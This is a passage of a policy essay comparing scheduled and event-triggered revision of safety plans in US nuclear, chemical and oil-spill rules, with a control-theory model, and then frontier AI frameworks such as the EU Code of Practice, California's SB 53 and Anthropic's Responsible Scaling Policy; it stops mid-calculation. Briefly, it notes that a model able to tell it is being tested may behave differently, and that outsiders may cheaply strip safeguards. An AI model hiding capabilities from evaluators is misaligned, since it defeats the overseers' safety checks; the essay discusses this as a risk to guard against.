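The United States does not require the ten-yearly Periodic Safety Review that most other countries with nuclear power use. The NRC licenses a plant for up to 40 years and can renew the licence for up to 20 more. When it wrote the renewal rules in the 1990s, it held that its ordinary oversight already kept each plant's licence requirements adequate, except possibly for some effects of ageing. It therefore limited the safety review for renewal largely to ageing.

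The NRC reasons that it does the work of a periodic review continuously. It bases inspectors at each plant, studies events across the fleet, and can order improvements when it learns of a new problem. If NRC staff discover that a type of pump can fail in an unexpected way, they can immediately write to every plant that has one.

Supporters of the ten-year review reply that routine oversight mostly checks a plant against its existing licence, and the NRC's backfit rule limits how far the agency can tighten that licence. Unless a new requirement is necessary for adequate protection or for compliance with existing rules, the agency generally has to show that it would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. An old plant can therefore lawfully remain below the standard for a new one without anyone listing all the differences and judging them together.

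The NRC's defenders see that as a strength, because they think an improvement should be judged by how much safety it adds rather than how modern it is. Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about how much to spend on old plants, which is a separate question from when to review them.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, an NRC task force recommended that plants reconfirm their earthquake and flood hazards every ten years. The agency eventually chose instead to have its own staff collect and assess new hazard information as it appeared. This can be quicker than a ten-year cycle, and it removes operators' incentive to avoid looking for new hazards. But a budget cut or a change of priorities could weaken the NRC's monitoring without any plant missing a deadline.

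### A formal comparison

Control engineers have studied a simplified version of this dispute. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) examines whether it is better to correct a drifting quantity at regular times or when it has drifted by a set amount. To apply this comparison to safety plans, let x be the gap between the plan and the plant. Each revision returns x to zero, after which it wanders at random in either direction. In suitable units, the average value of x² grows by one per unit of time between revisions.

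Take the fixed schedule first, with a revision every h units of time. At time t after a revision, the average of x² is t. The mean squared error over the whole interval is therefore

(1/h) ∫₀ʰ t dt = h/2.

Now suppose the operator revises only when x reaches a or −a. The average of x² grows at the same rate as time, and x² is always a² when a revision happens, so revisions come every a² units of time on average.

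The error depends on how long x spends at each distance from zero. Over many cycles, the probability density of x is a triangle, f(x) = (a − |x|)/a². It peaks at zero, where every cycle starts, and falls in a straight line to nothing at a and −a, where every cycle ends. The mean squared error is

2 ∫₀ᵃ x²(a − x)/a² dx = 2(a²/3 − a²/4) = a²/6.

A fair comparison gives both rules the same average number of revisions, which requires h = a². The schedule's mean squared error is then h/2 and the trigger's is h/6, a third as large.

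If h is one year and a is 1, the error is 0.5 under the schedule and about 0.17 under the trigger. Both produce one revision a year on average, and the schedule would need one every four months to match the trigger's error. Under the annual schedule, the gap exceeds 1 at about 32 per cent of reviews, while under the trigger it never exceeds 1. The trigger does better because it causes no revisions in quiet periods and several in turbulent ones.

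Åström and Bernhardsson also report a larger advantage, a factor of about 4.7, over a conventional periodic controller that spreads its correction over the interval. The factor of three isolates the effect of timing. They found that the advantage over the conventional controller grows when the interval is long and the system is unstable, meaning that a deviation causes further deviation. Some hazards behave like this, for instance when one deferred repair makes the next one harder.

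*Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 2002) limits its claim for event-based control to "some simple systems". Later work extends the result somewhat. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) reports an advantage for a class of more complicated systems, and *Sporadic control of first order linear stochastic systems* finds that event-based control can still do better when there is a minimum time between corrections, as any real system needs.

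For safety plans, the most important assumption is that somebody observes x continuously and without error. The observation doesn't have to be continuous. In the one-year example, checking x about every five weeks raises the trigger's error from 0.17 to about 0.24 (by a formula in the 1999 paper), which is still less than half the schedule's 0.5. The assumption of error-free observation is much harder to give up. If the plan depends on a quantity that nobody monitors, the trigger never fires. The expected squared error for that quantity is 10 after ten years and keeps growing, while an annual review that examined the quantity would hold the average at 0.5.

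The model also includes the effort of revising but assumes that observing takes none. That is reasonable for an electronic sensor, but finding out how far a chemical plant's plan has drifted may take most of the work of a full review. The result therefore strongly supports triggers for quantities that are easy to measure, such as the tonnes in a tank, but hardly supports them for safety culture.

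### Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI

AI developers may be able to observe more of their systems automatically than the operator of an oil platform can. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan and colleagues (2024) propose to use this in a management system that helps developers write the first safety case and then partly automates its revision. They argue that safety cases in other sectors are usually written before deployment and need few later updates, and that revising them by hand is expensive. An AI system's abilities, its users and the understanding of its risks can all change too quickly for that approach.

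The proposal takes two methods from self-driving cars. One is to write the safety argument in a form that software can check and link its claims to information about the system. When the system changes, the developer can then see which claims depended on the old version. The other is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold attached to a claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false, and the developer can trace which conclusions relied on it.

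Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe to release because it cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The argument rests on a claim that the model solves fewer than 5 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking tasks, with the success rate as the indicator. Users then build a tool that lets the model retry failed steps, and in a new test it solves 12 per cent. The system flags the claim and the conclusion that depends on it, that the model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. Arguments about biological weapons that never relied on the hacking tests need no revision because of the new result. Flagging the affected claims is more precise than a trigger that calls for "a review" after a significant change, and it should reduce the patchwork editing that makes long plans hard to follow.

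Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the method on a template for a safety case about offensive cyber abilities. They do not show that it has worked over years on a deployed model, and they accept that getting the original argument right is still especially important for the most severe risks. An indicator can show that a claim stated in the safety case has failed, but it cannot supply a claim that its writers left out.

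Measurements of a model's abilities are also less reliable than measurements of how many tonnes a tank holds. A test may understate what a model can do because the testers used weak prompts or too few attempts, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in use. The measured ability can then stay below the threshold after the real ability has passed it. Repeating the same test would not help, because every run could contain the same error. Developers would have to vary the tests and bring in people who did not design them.

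Someone must also be required to act when an indicator crosses its threshold. Cârlan and colleagues suggest connecting the system to the developer's decisions about safety, so that an alert reaches people who can restrict or withdraw a model. Without that connection, the model would still be running even though the developer had an accurate, up-to-date record that its safety case had failed.

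## The case for both, and how triggers are chosen

A trigger shortens the wait for a revision after a change that somebody notices, while a schedule's maximum interval limits the wait after one that nobody notices. Simple arithmetic shows how much each contributes.

Suppose important changes happen at random times and an operator reviews its plan every 12 months. A change is as likely to come just after a review as just before one, so on average the plan stays wrong for six months. The operator then adds triggers, which catch 60 per cent of the changes and lead to a revision a month later. The other 40 per cent still wait for the annual review, and the average wait falls to

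0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 months.

An operator that relied on reviews alone would need one every six months to do as well. If it relied on triggers alone, the changes they caught would still wait only a month, but the 40 per cent they missed would wait indefinitely.

More generally, if triggers catch a share p of the changes after a delay of d months, and reviews come every T months, the average wait is pd + (1 − p)T/2. With a five-year interval, the triggers in the example give an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 30 = 12.6 months. Halving the interval would cut that to 6.6 months, and halving the share of changes that the triggers miss would cut it to 6.8. Better triggers can therefore offset the effect of a longer interval on the average wait, but they don't shorten the longest wait, because a change they miss just after a five-year review still waits five years.

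This calculation optimistically assumes that each review finds everything. If each annual review finds only half of the changes that the triggers missed, those changes wait 18 months on average, and the average for all changes rises from 3 months to 7.8. The calculation also counts every change equally, but the changes that the triggers miss may be worse than the others, because someone who understood how serious a change was would probably have reported it.

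Another objection is that a schedule may weaken the triggers, because an engineer who knows a review is due in the spring may leave an awkward change until then. But even if adding the annual review cut the share of changes caught by triggers from 60 to 30 per cent, the average wait would be 4.5 months, and no change would wait indefinitely unless the reviews missed it too. The argument for having both is fairly robust, but choosing triggers that catch a large share of the changes is harder.

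### What triggers watch

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates oil terminals and other onshore sites that could cause substantial harm by spilling oil into water. *Facility response plans* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the operator to resubmit the revised parts of its plan within 60 days of any change at the facility that may materially affect the response to a worst-case discharge. This covers changes to the site's layout, the type of oil, the spill contractor's capabilities, and the site's own equipment or emergency procedures, as well as any other change that materially affects how the operator would carry out the plan.

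Several of these triggers concern changes in response capacity. If the contractor sells half its boats, the plan is wrong even though the terminal has not changed. The offshore rule requires a revision for any change of a contractor's name. EPA is more lenient. A terminal that switches to an equally capable contractor need only send EPA a copy of the change, and EPA does not have to approve it.

Other triggers are tied to the worst-case scenario. A parallel rule for hazardous substances, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies when the maximum quantity on site rises or falls enough to materially change the resources needed for a response. It covers changes that may affect the "potential for" a worst-case discharge as well as the response to one, so a modification that makes such a discharge more likely could require a revision even if the discharge would be no larger.

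A third group of triggers responds to changes in the hazard or site itself. The Code of Federal Regulations requires operators of liquefied natural gas plants to review their plans and procedures when they install a new component or significantly change an old one, and also at a maximum interval. Similarly, the Code's *Response Plans for Onshore Oil Pipelines* requires a revision when, for example, an operator extends a pipeline into an area that the plan does not cover or relocates it in a way that changes the worst-case discharge.

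Changes inside a facility are relatively easy to notice because the operator usually makes them. New knowledge from outside is harder to notice. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) gives a chemical plant three years to update its risk management plan after EPA first lists a substance that the plant holds. This trigger is easy to apply because EPA publishes the listing with a date. But it covers only knowledge that has led EPA to list a substance. If a toxicologist showed that a chemical already on the list was more dangerous than people thought, this clause would not require the plant to update its plan.

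Incidents can also trigger reviews. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Plan review update and recordkeeping procedures* requires a railway's oil-spill plan to include procedures for reviewing the plan after any discharge that requires its activation. For pipelines, an appendix of non-mandatory guidance recommends a review after a worst-case discharge. That is a weak trigger, because a worst-case discharge is by definition the largest foreseeable one, and smaller spills happen more often and can also reveal an out-of-date phone number or missing boom. Exercises could reveal these problems more cheaply, but under the offshore rule a bad exercise leads to a revision only if the regulator asks for one.

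The last group of triggers concerns changes to the wider plans on which the operator's plan depends. A pipeline operator must revise its plan if a change in the national or area spill plan significantly affects which equipment is appropriate. EPA also requires terminal operators to check the relevant parts of those plans every year. This makes sense because operators don't write these plans and may not hear when they change. The annual check helps operators notice when a trigger has been met, and it takes much less effort than a full review. Operators could do the same for other quantities that change gradually without an announcement.

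### A factor of two: chemical accidents

Most of these clauses depend on words such as "material" and "significant", but two US rules use numbers. EPA's chemical accident rule requires operators to estimate the distance from a worst-case release to an "endpoint", roughly the point beyond which the toxic cloud, heat or blast should no longer cause serious injury. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review and update* requires operators to review this analysis at least every five years, and to revise it within six months of any change at the site that might reasonably be expected to increase or decrease the distance by a factor of two or more.

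The distance grows much more slowly than the quantity released. EPA's *When to Revise OCA*, a guidance page on the off-site consequence analysis, says that for most substances the quantity has to change by more than a factor of five to double or halve the distance. If a fivefold increase is just enough to double the distance, and the relationship is a power law, the distance is proportional to the quantity raised to the power 0.43 (log 2 / log 5).

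For example, a site's largest vessel might hold 10 tonnes, with a distance to the endpoint of 2 kilometres. Replacing it with a 40-tonne vessel would raise the distance to about 3.6 kilometres, which is less than double, so the trigger would not apply. A 60-tonne vessel would raise the distance to about 4.3 kilometres, and the operator would have to revise the analysis.

The trigger is less sensitive than it sounds. The 40-tonne vessel raises the distance by about 80 per cent, but because area grows with the square of the distance, the area inside the circle grows to about 3.3 times its original size. If people are spread evenly around the site, the number at risk more than triples without requiring a revision. A coarse trigger may still be reasonable, given how rough such estimates are, but it leaves a lot to be found at the five-year review.

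In the creeping inventory example from the case for fixed schedules, the operator added 7 per cent every six months. If all of that went into the largest vessel, the quantity there would take 12 years to increase fivefold, even measured from the original quantity. Two five-year reviews would happen before then, and by the first the quantity would have almost doubled. New houses inside the circle would not affect the trigger, because they leave the distance unchanged.

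### Twenty-five per cent or 30 minutes: nuclear evacuation

US nuclear plants must estimate how long it would take to evacuate their emergency planning zones. In its guidance, the NRC asks for the time to move 90 per cent of the population and the time to move everyone, and says that officials would typically use the 90 per cent figure to decide what to tell people. The estimates go out of date as towns grow. After the 2000 census showed population changes around certain plants, the NRC raised the issue with operators in *Update of Evacuation Time Estimates* (2001), but at the time it had no numerical trigger for updating the estimates.

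The NRC (2011) first proposed a 10 per cent change in population as the trigger. The final rule instead requires a new evacuation time estimate when population growth lengthens the longest evacuation time by 25 per cent or 30 minutes, whichever is less. Because 25 per cent of two hours is 30 minutes, the percentage applies to times under two hours and the 30-minute limit applies to longer ones.

Suppose 9,000 cars have to leave over a bridge that carries 1,500 an hour. The evacuation takes six hours, so the limit on added time is 30 minutes. If the population and the number of cars grow by 8 per cent, the evacuation takes about 29 minutes longer and the operator can keep the old estimate. If they grow by 9 per cent, it takes about 32 minutes longer and the operator must produce a new estimate.

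At a second plant, 2,400 cars leave on roads that carry 1,600 an hour, so it takes 90 minutes for them all to get out. The trigger there is a 25 per cent increase in that time, or 22.5 minutes. If the number of cars grows by 24 per cent, the time rises by just under 22 minutes, which does not meet the trigger. Growth of 26 per cent adds just over 23 minutes and does.

The original proposal would have treated both plants alike, although 10 per cent growth adds 36 minutes to the first evacuation and only nine to the second. Real evacuation times don't rise in such strict proportion to population, because people take time to collect their children and pack, but the final trigger is still closer to what matters in an emergency. Its one gap is that it applies only to increases. If the population falls, the estimated evacuation time will be too long, and officials might tell people to shelter indoors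 because they wrongly think there is no time to leave.

Between censuses, operators must estimate the population once a year, so someone has to check for the change that the trigger is meant to detect. They must also produce a new estimate after every ten-yearly census, however much the population has changed. NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question (EPFAQ)* (2022) shows how long a scheduled update can take. Operators have 365 days from the release of the census data to submit the new estimate, and must submit it at least 180 days before using it to recommend protective action. The pandemic delayed the 2020 census data, and the NRC counted the 365 days from 16 September 2021. An operator that submitted on the last permitted day could not have used its estimate until March 2023, almost three years after census day.

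The rule may change. In July 2026 the NRC published *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a large package of proposals that would remove "prescriptive language of lesser safety significance" from its emergency planning rules. The NRC said the package would make performance-based planning available to all types of reactor. The summary of the proposal does not mention evacuation estimates, so it is unclear whether the trigger would remain. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that the agency was on course to finish its rule changes by 23 November.

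### Number or judgement

In EPA's rule for oil terminals, "material" or "materially" appears six times in the paragraph that lists the triggers. An operator and an inspector can disagree about what counts as material, and the operator decides first. If the trigger is a number, both can do the same calculation. Numeric triggers also depend less on experienced officials, which matters when a regulator is losing them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports above-normal staff losses at the NRC, and an NRC commissioner told Congress that those leaving were the most senior people.

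But a numerical trigger covers only the quantity in its formula, and an operator can avoid it by ordering a vessel just below the limit. It also still requires some judgement. The chemical rule applies when a change "might reasonably be expected" to double the distance, so somebody has to suspect a large effect before anyone calculates it.

The pipeline rule combines a general duty with examples. The operator must act on any new condition or information that would substantially affect how it carries out the plan. The rule lists eight examples, including a new spill contractor and a new "qualified individual", the person with authority to start the response and spend money on it. The list makes the common cases clear, and the general duty covers changes not on it. This seems better than using only a numerical limit or only the word "material", and a regulator could add a numerical limit to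 the examples without narrowing the duty.

### The starting point for measuring change

A numerical trigger also needs a baseline. The nuclear rule measures growth from the plant's current approved or updated evacuation estimate, so small increases add up. At the six-hour plant, growth of 3 per cent a year reaches 9.3 per cent in the third year and requires a new estimate.

The chemical rule is less clear because it refers to changes that double or halve the distance without stating whether the operator must combine changes made in different years. Suppose one modification multiplies the distance by 1.5 and another does the same two years later. Neither reaches the trigger alone, but together they multiply the distance by 2.25. Stating that changes are measured from the last submitted analysis would remove the doubt.

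### Before or after the change

Operators know about some changes in advance and discover others only after they happen. EPA sets different deadlines for the two when a site first becomes subject to its rule on oil-spill plans. If a planned modification brings the site under the rule, the operator must submit a plan before the modified part starts operating. If an unplanned event does, the operator has six months to submit one.

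The distinction disappears once a site has a plan. The 60 days then start from the change itself, even if the operator spent a year designing it, so a terminal can open a much larger tank and use it for two months before sending EPA the revised pages. There seems to be little reason to give a planned change this grace period. Some other rules are stricter. A chemical plant must update its plan by the day it first holds a new regulated substance above the threshold quantity, and nuclear operators need permission in advance to weaken an emergency plan.

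For changes that have already happened, the pipeline rule separates the operator's own copy from the regulator's. The operator must modify its plan immediately and then has 30 days to submit the change. The crews can therefore work from the corrected plan while the paperwork is on its way. Deadlines elsewhere vary widely:

| Plan | After a trigger | Maximum interval |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil facility | Submit within 15 days | 2 years |
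| Onshore oil pipeline | Modify at once, submit within 30 days | 5 years |
| Onshore oil terminal | Submit within 60 days | 5 years (review by EPA, for sites that could do the most harm) |
| Railway carrying oil | Modify at once, submit within 90 days | 5 years |
| Chemical plant's worst-case analysis | Revise within six months | 5 years |
| Nuclear evacuation estimate | Submit within 365 days | 10 years, after each census |

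The longer deadlines at the bottom are partly justified, because doing a traffic study takes longer than updating a page of contacts. The differences among the oil plans are harder to explain. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) receives both the pipeline and railway revisions, but it gives railways three times as long.

These deadlines probably matter less than the effort put into them suggests. With a five-year interval and triggers that catch 60 per cent of changes, cutting the delay from two months to half a month shortens the average wait from 13.2 months to 12.3. The average wait falls further, to 10.4 months, if the delay stays at two months but the triggers catch 70 per cent of changes. For a hazard that can cause serious harm within weeks, however, the deadline may determine whether the revision comes in time.

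### Partial revisions and the clock

Most triggers lead to a partial revision. The terminal operator resubmits only the "revised portions", and the pipeline operator submits only the change. This is quick, and the regulator's staff can see what is new. But nobody has to check whether the new part fits the rest of the plan, or whether several small changes have made the whole plan inadequate. Under the pipeline rule, that check happens at the scheduled review, which must cover the plan "in full".

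That division of labour works only if a partial revision leaves the deadline for the next full review unchanged, as it does under the British offshore rules. Under the chemical rule, an early revision resets the deadline, which is easier to defend because the operator has to update and resubmit the whole risk management plan.

The pipeline rule is more awkward because its five-year period starts at different points for different pipelines. For those that could cause "substantial harm", it runs from the last submission. This presumably means the last submission of a whole plan, since the rule refers separately to submitting "the change", but the text could be clearer. For the more dangerous pipelines, which could cause "significant and substantial harm", it runs from the last approval. The version of the rule issued by PHMSA's predecessor, RSPA (1997), counted from submission for all of them.

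Because the five-year interval for more dangerous pipelines runs from approval, a slow regulator can make it longer than the interval for less dangerous ones. An operator may run a more dangerous pipeline for up to two years while it waits for a decision, provided it certifies that it has the people and equipment to respond. If PHMSA takes the full two years, the next complete resubmission is due seven years after the operator submitted the plan, though the operator must still make changes as they arise. The operator of a less dangerous pipeline who submitted a plan on the same day must resubmit after five years.

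### Who may declare a trigger

The operator usually knows first that something has changed, but it also pays for the revision. Rules can reduce this conflict of interest by letting other people declare the trigger. For example, an EPA regional administrator who thinks a terminal has miscalculated its worst-case discharge may set the figure used for planning. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the operator then has 60 days to ask for reconsideration, and may afterwards appeal to the head of EPA. The appeal protects the operator from an unreasonable official, but EPA only has to decide "as rapidly as practicable", so a dispute could delay the revision for a long time.

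Members of the public have a narrower right. Anyone who believes that a site could cause substantial harm may petition EPA to decide whether it needs a spill plan, and EPA must respond. The rule gives no similar right to petition on the grounds that an existing plan is out of date. A neighbour who notices that a contractor's depot has closed can write to EPA, but EPA has no specific duty to reply.

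Some triggers apply without anyone having to allege that a plan is inadequate. A plant may have to revise its plan because the Census Bureau publishes new figures or EPA lists a substance, and neither agency has an interest in whether that plant must do so. Such triggers are very hard to ignore, and regulators should probably use more of them, but they exist only where some outside body already collects the information.

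The NRC's proposals of July 2026 would move in the other direction for plant modifications. Operators could use risk calculations to show that a change causes no more than a "minimal" increase in accident frequency or equipment failure. They could also change some methods of analysis without the NRC's prior review, provided they had an acceptable programme for checking their models. This could make judgements of small changes more accurate, but it would give operators more control over both the calculation and the decision that depends on it.

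### Deriving triggers from assumptions

Regulators write one list of triggers for hundreds of sites, so the list can't reflect what is specific to each site. An operator can derive its own triggers by identifying the assumptions behind its plan. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed a method for this called assumption-based planning, originally for the US Army. Dewar described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002).

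The planners first list the assumptions behind the plan. They then look for those that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan would have to change significantly if they failed, and "vulnerable", meaning that plausible events could make them fail during the plan's lifetime. For each of these assumptions, they choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show it becoming more or less vulnerable. Finally, they choose shaping actions to help keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

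For example, a pipeline operator might have to get the first response crews and equipment to the scene within 12 hours of discovering a worst-case discharge, and its plan might assume that a contractor can get there in nine. That assumption is load-bearing, and it is vulnerable if the contractor's depot lease ends next year. One signpost would be news that the contractor is looking for new premises, and another would be a slow arrival in a call-out test. As a shaping action, the operator could write a notice period into the contract. As a hedge, it could store some equipment beside the river.

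The signpost becomes a trigger once the operator decides who will watch it, what value calls for action and what happens next. The value should allow for the time needed to respond. Suppose worsening traffic adds 15 minutes a month to the journey, and it takes four months to find another contractor and revise the plan. The journey will lengthen by an hour in those four months, so the operator should act when it reaches 11 hours. If the operator waited until 12, the journey would exceed the legal limit for the next four months. A signpost can give warning of a change, whereas most of the legal triggers apply only after one has happened.

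The same method would suit an AI developer, even if the law or its own framework already contains triggers. For instance, if its safety plan assumes that outsiders cannot cheaply remove a model's safeguards, the signpost could be a demonstration that someone has removed them from a similar model for less than a stated sum. The developer would need someone who follows the research and has the authority to reopen the plan.

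Assumption-based planning can't provide a signpost for an assumption that nobody has identified. Planners can reduce the number of unidentified assumptions by searching the text for confident uses of "will", asking newcomers what puzzles them, or imagining that the plan has failed and working out why, but they can't know how many remain. The nuclear evacuation rule seems to have contained one, since its deadline presupposes that census data become available on a single, obvious date. In 2021 the data came out in stages, and an industry group and an engineering firm had to ask the NRC which release counted. The problem was noticed because someone had to apply the rule, and asking the NRC settled it. But an assumption about how people will behave in an accident may not be tested until the accident happens.

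The maximum interval is the main protection against such assumptions, but reviewers who only go through the list will confirm each item and miss them again. Reviewers are more likely to find them if they ask people who did not write the plan to work out how they would handle the accident today, and only then compare the answers with the text.

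## What frontier AI laws and company frameworks require

The EU's rules on when an AI developer must review its safety plan combine a fixed interval with triggers, as the American offshore spill rule does. They are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties come from the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", a small number of the most advanced ones.

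The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026. The Commission has therefore had just a few months to use them.

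### The 12-month assessment

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the revision rule in Measure 1.3. A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months, counted from when it places the model on the market. It must do so earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". The measure gives three examples of such grounds:

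- the company is going to change how it develops models, and the change could foreseeably make the risks from at least one of them unacceptable;
- a serious incident or near miss, involving its own models or similar ones, suggests that the risks from at least one of its models are unacceptable;
- the risks from at least one model have changed materially or are likely to, for instance because safeguards have become less effective or the model has gained new capabilities.

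These triggers are broader than most of the industrial ones. A near miss at a competitor can count as a trigger, whereas a spill at another company's platform doesn't by itself oblige an offshore operator to revise anything. The words "will be" also mean that a company should act on a change it expects, before that change makes the framework wrong. However, the company decides whether its grounds are reasonable and whether the effect is material, so the Code, like the offshore rule, is weak when a company would rather not know that its plan needs revising.

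The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. Adequacy is whether the framework suits the risks, given how the company develops, sells and uses its models now and expects to over the next 12 months. Looking a year ahead makes sense because the next scheduled assessment may be a year away. For adherence, the company records each time it failed to follow the framework and why, identifies what it needs to do to keep following it, and makes a remediation plan if it might fail again. The outside compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues compared would cover only adherence.

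After the scheduled assessment, the Code requires the company to make any appropriate update "without undue delay". Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. The company must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. The update does not need the AI Office's approval, and the framework describes how the company decides that an update is confirmed.

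The chapter sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but not for assessing or rewriting the framework afterwards. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Some flexibility is sensible, since finding the cause takes longer than reporting the event, but a limit of 60 or 90 days for the assessment would still have left enough time.

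How the 12 months work for a company with several models is also unclear. If each release restarted the count, a company that released a model every six months would never reach the deadline. The more natural reading is that each model has its own annual cycle, so the earliest date applies.

Samwald and colleagues also include a forecasting requirement, which few industrial rules have. A company's framework divides each systemic risk into tiers, and the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. The estimate works like a signpost in assumption-based planning. If a company expects to reach the next tier in nine months but needs a year to build its new safeguards, it knows in advance that they will be three months late.

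### Tests and reports on individual models

In Measure 1.2 of the Code, "trigger points" are the points at which a company runs lighter, often automated, tests on a model, not triggers for revising the plan. The company chooses these points and justifies its choice in the framework. It might define them by time, training compute, stage of development, or the number of users and the tools that the model can reach.

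For example, a company might test a model every month and again before giving it access to the internet. If a monthly test shows an unexpected skill at hacking, the company has to assess the model more thoroughly and may have to add safeguards. It would need to revise its framework only if the result also cast doubt on it, perhaps because none of the tiers covered hacking.

A third set of rules covers the model report, in which a company explains to the AI Office why the risks from a particular model are acceptable. The report resembles a safety case. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. Examples of such grounds are that:

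- a condition that the company listed in advance has come about;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed or will change materially;
- people are using the model differently or building it into different systems;
- it or a similar model has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
- new developments suggest that the earlier tests were misleading, or testing methods have materially improved.

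The last example matters because it can apply even when the model hasn't changed. If researchers invent a test that reveals abilities the earlier tests missed, the company may have to redo its assessment of a model that has been on sale for months, much as a new estimate of the earthquake hazard under an old building can prompt a new assessment of the building.

Measure 7.6 also treats planned changes more strictly than other events. If the company deliberately changes a model on the market, it must finish the full risk assessment and update the report before users get the new version. EPA's rule for oil terminals, by contrast, gives the operator 60 days after the change. For unplanned events, the Code requires only an update "within a reasonable amount of time".

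The most capable models also need an update at least every six months, with three exceptions. The company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to or safer than a reference model under the Code's criteria.

The first exception weakens the schedule. Suppose a company submits a report in January and leaves the model alone. In April, hobbyists publish a cheap way around its safeguards. The company should update the report, but only if it notices the method and considers it material. If it doesn't, it could still find the problem while preparing a July update, but the exception lets it skip that update because the model is unchanged. The next scheduled chance to find the problem would be the annual framework assessment.

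### California's yearly review

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must also describe how it revisits the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update, but it chooses those criteria itself.

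The 30-day deadline resembles those in the spill rules, but an offshore operator's 15 days start from a significant change in its circumstances, while a Californian developer's 30 days start when it changes its own document. Suppose the developer learns in March that one of its capability thresholds is too high, and its yearly review is due in December. If it corrects the threshold in April, it must publish and explain the correction within 30 days. If it leaves the text alone until December, the 30 days don't start before then.

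The duty to publish changes therefore doesn't require a developer to make any. It could even slightly discourage prompt revision, because the developer must publicly explain every correction but doesn't have to explain leaving the text alone. Publishing changes is still useful because outsiders can see what changed and challenge the reasons. But before December, the developer would have to reconsider the threshold only if its own criteria required it.

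*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on developers, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report adds that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The more closely those laws follow California's approach, the more they too will depend on developers to choose good triggers.

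### Anthropic's move from a compute trigger to timed reports

Anthropic issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and eight more by July 2026. The second version came almost 13 months after the first, but the last five appeared within 20 weeks. Anthropic's published documents show that it revised the text as needs arose rather than on a fixed schedule. It made changes when it wanted a different approach, when readers pointed out an ambiguity or when staff found a definition hard to apply.

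Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment of a model's abilities after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling both, for example, raises effective compute fourfold. The effective compute trigger is appealing because it is tied to the main causes of new abilities and the developer can calculate it from its own records.

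The six-month period was previously three months. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It explained that the delay had let staff get better at drawing out the model's full abilities, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. The reason is plausible and the delay was small, though a sceptic could object that the company missed its deadline and then gave itself a longer one. Anthropic had found that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve their methods, a familiar problem when reviews are so frequent that they become routine.

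The same review mentions an opposite problem, in which Anthropic had replaced some placeholder tasks in its tests with better ones but, on one reading of its policy, should have revised the policy too. A plan that specifies every test goes out of date each time the tests improve.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026 and is better known for dropping an earlier pledge to pause, replaced the compute trigger with a schedule for publishing reports. Under the latest version, 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the report to cover all the company's released models and any internal ones it has judged to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. The report must discuss the dangers, the safeguards and whether the benefits justify the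 remaining risk, which an assessment of the models' abilities alone would not show.

Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In the policy itself, Anthropic mostly cites competition, since one company cannot control the total risk from the industry, and the rigidity of listing safeguards in advance. It explains the slower schedule most clearly in the changelog for version 3.4, where it says it wants the reports to be more thorough than the documents it publishes with each model and to stay applicable for several months.

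A simple calculation shows what the change in timing does. To illustrate its definition of faster progress, Anthropic supposes that effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, and that doubling the rate of progress would make it grow 81-fold. These are not measurements. The time needed for a fourfold rise is

log 4 / log 9 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months, at the normal rate, and

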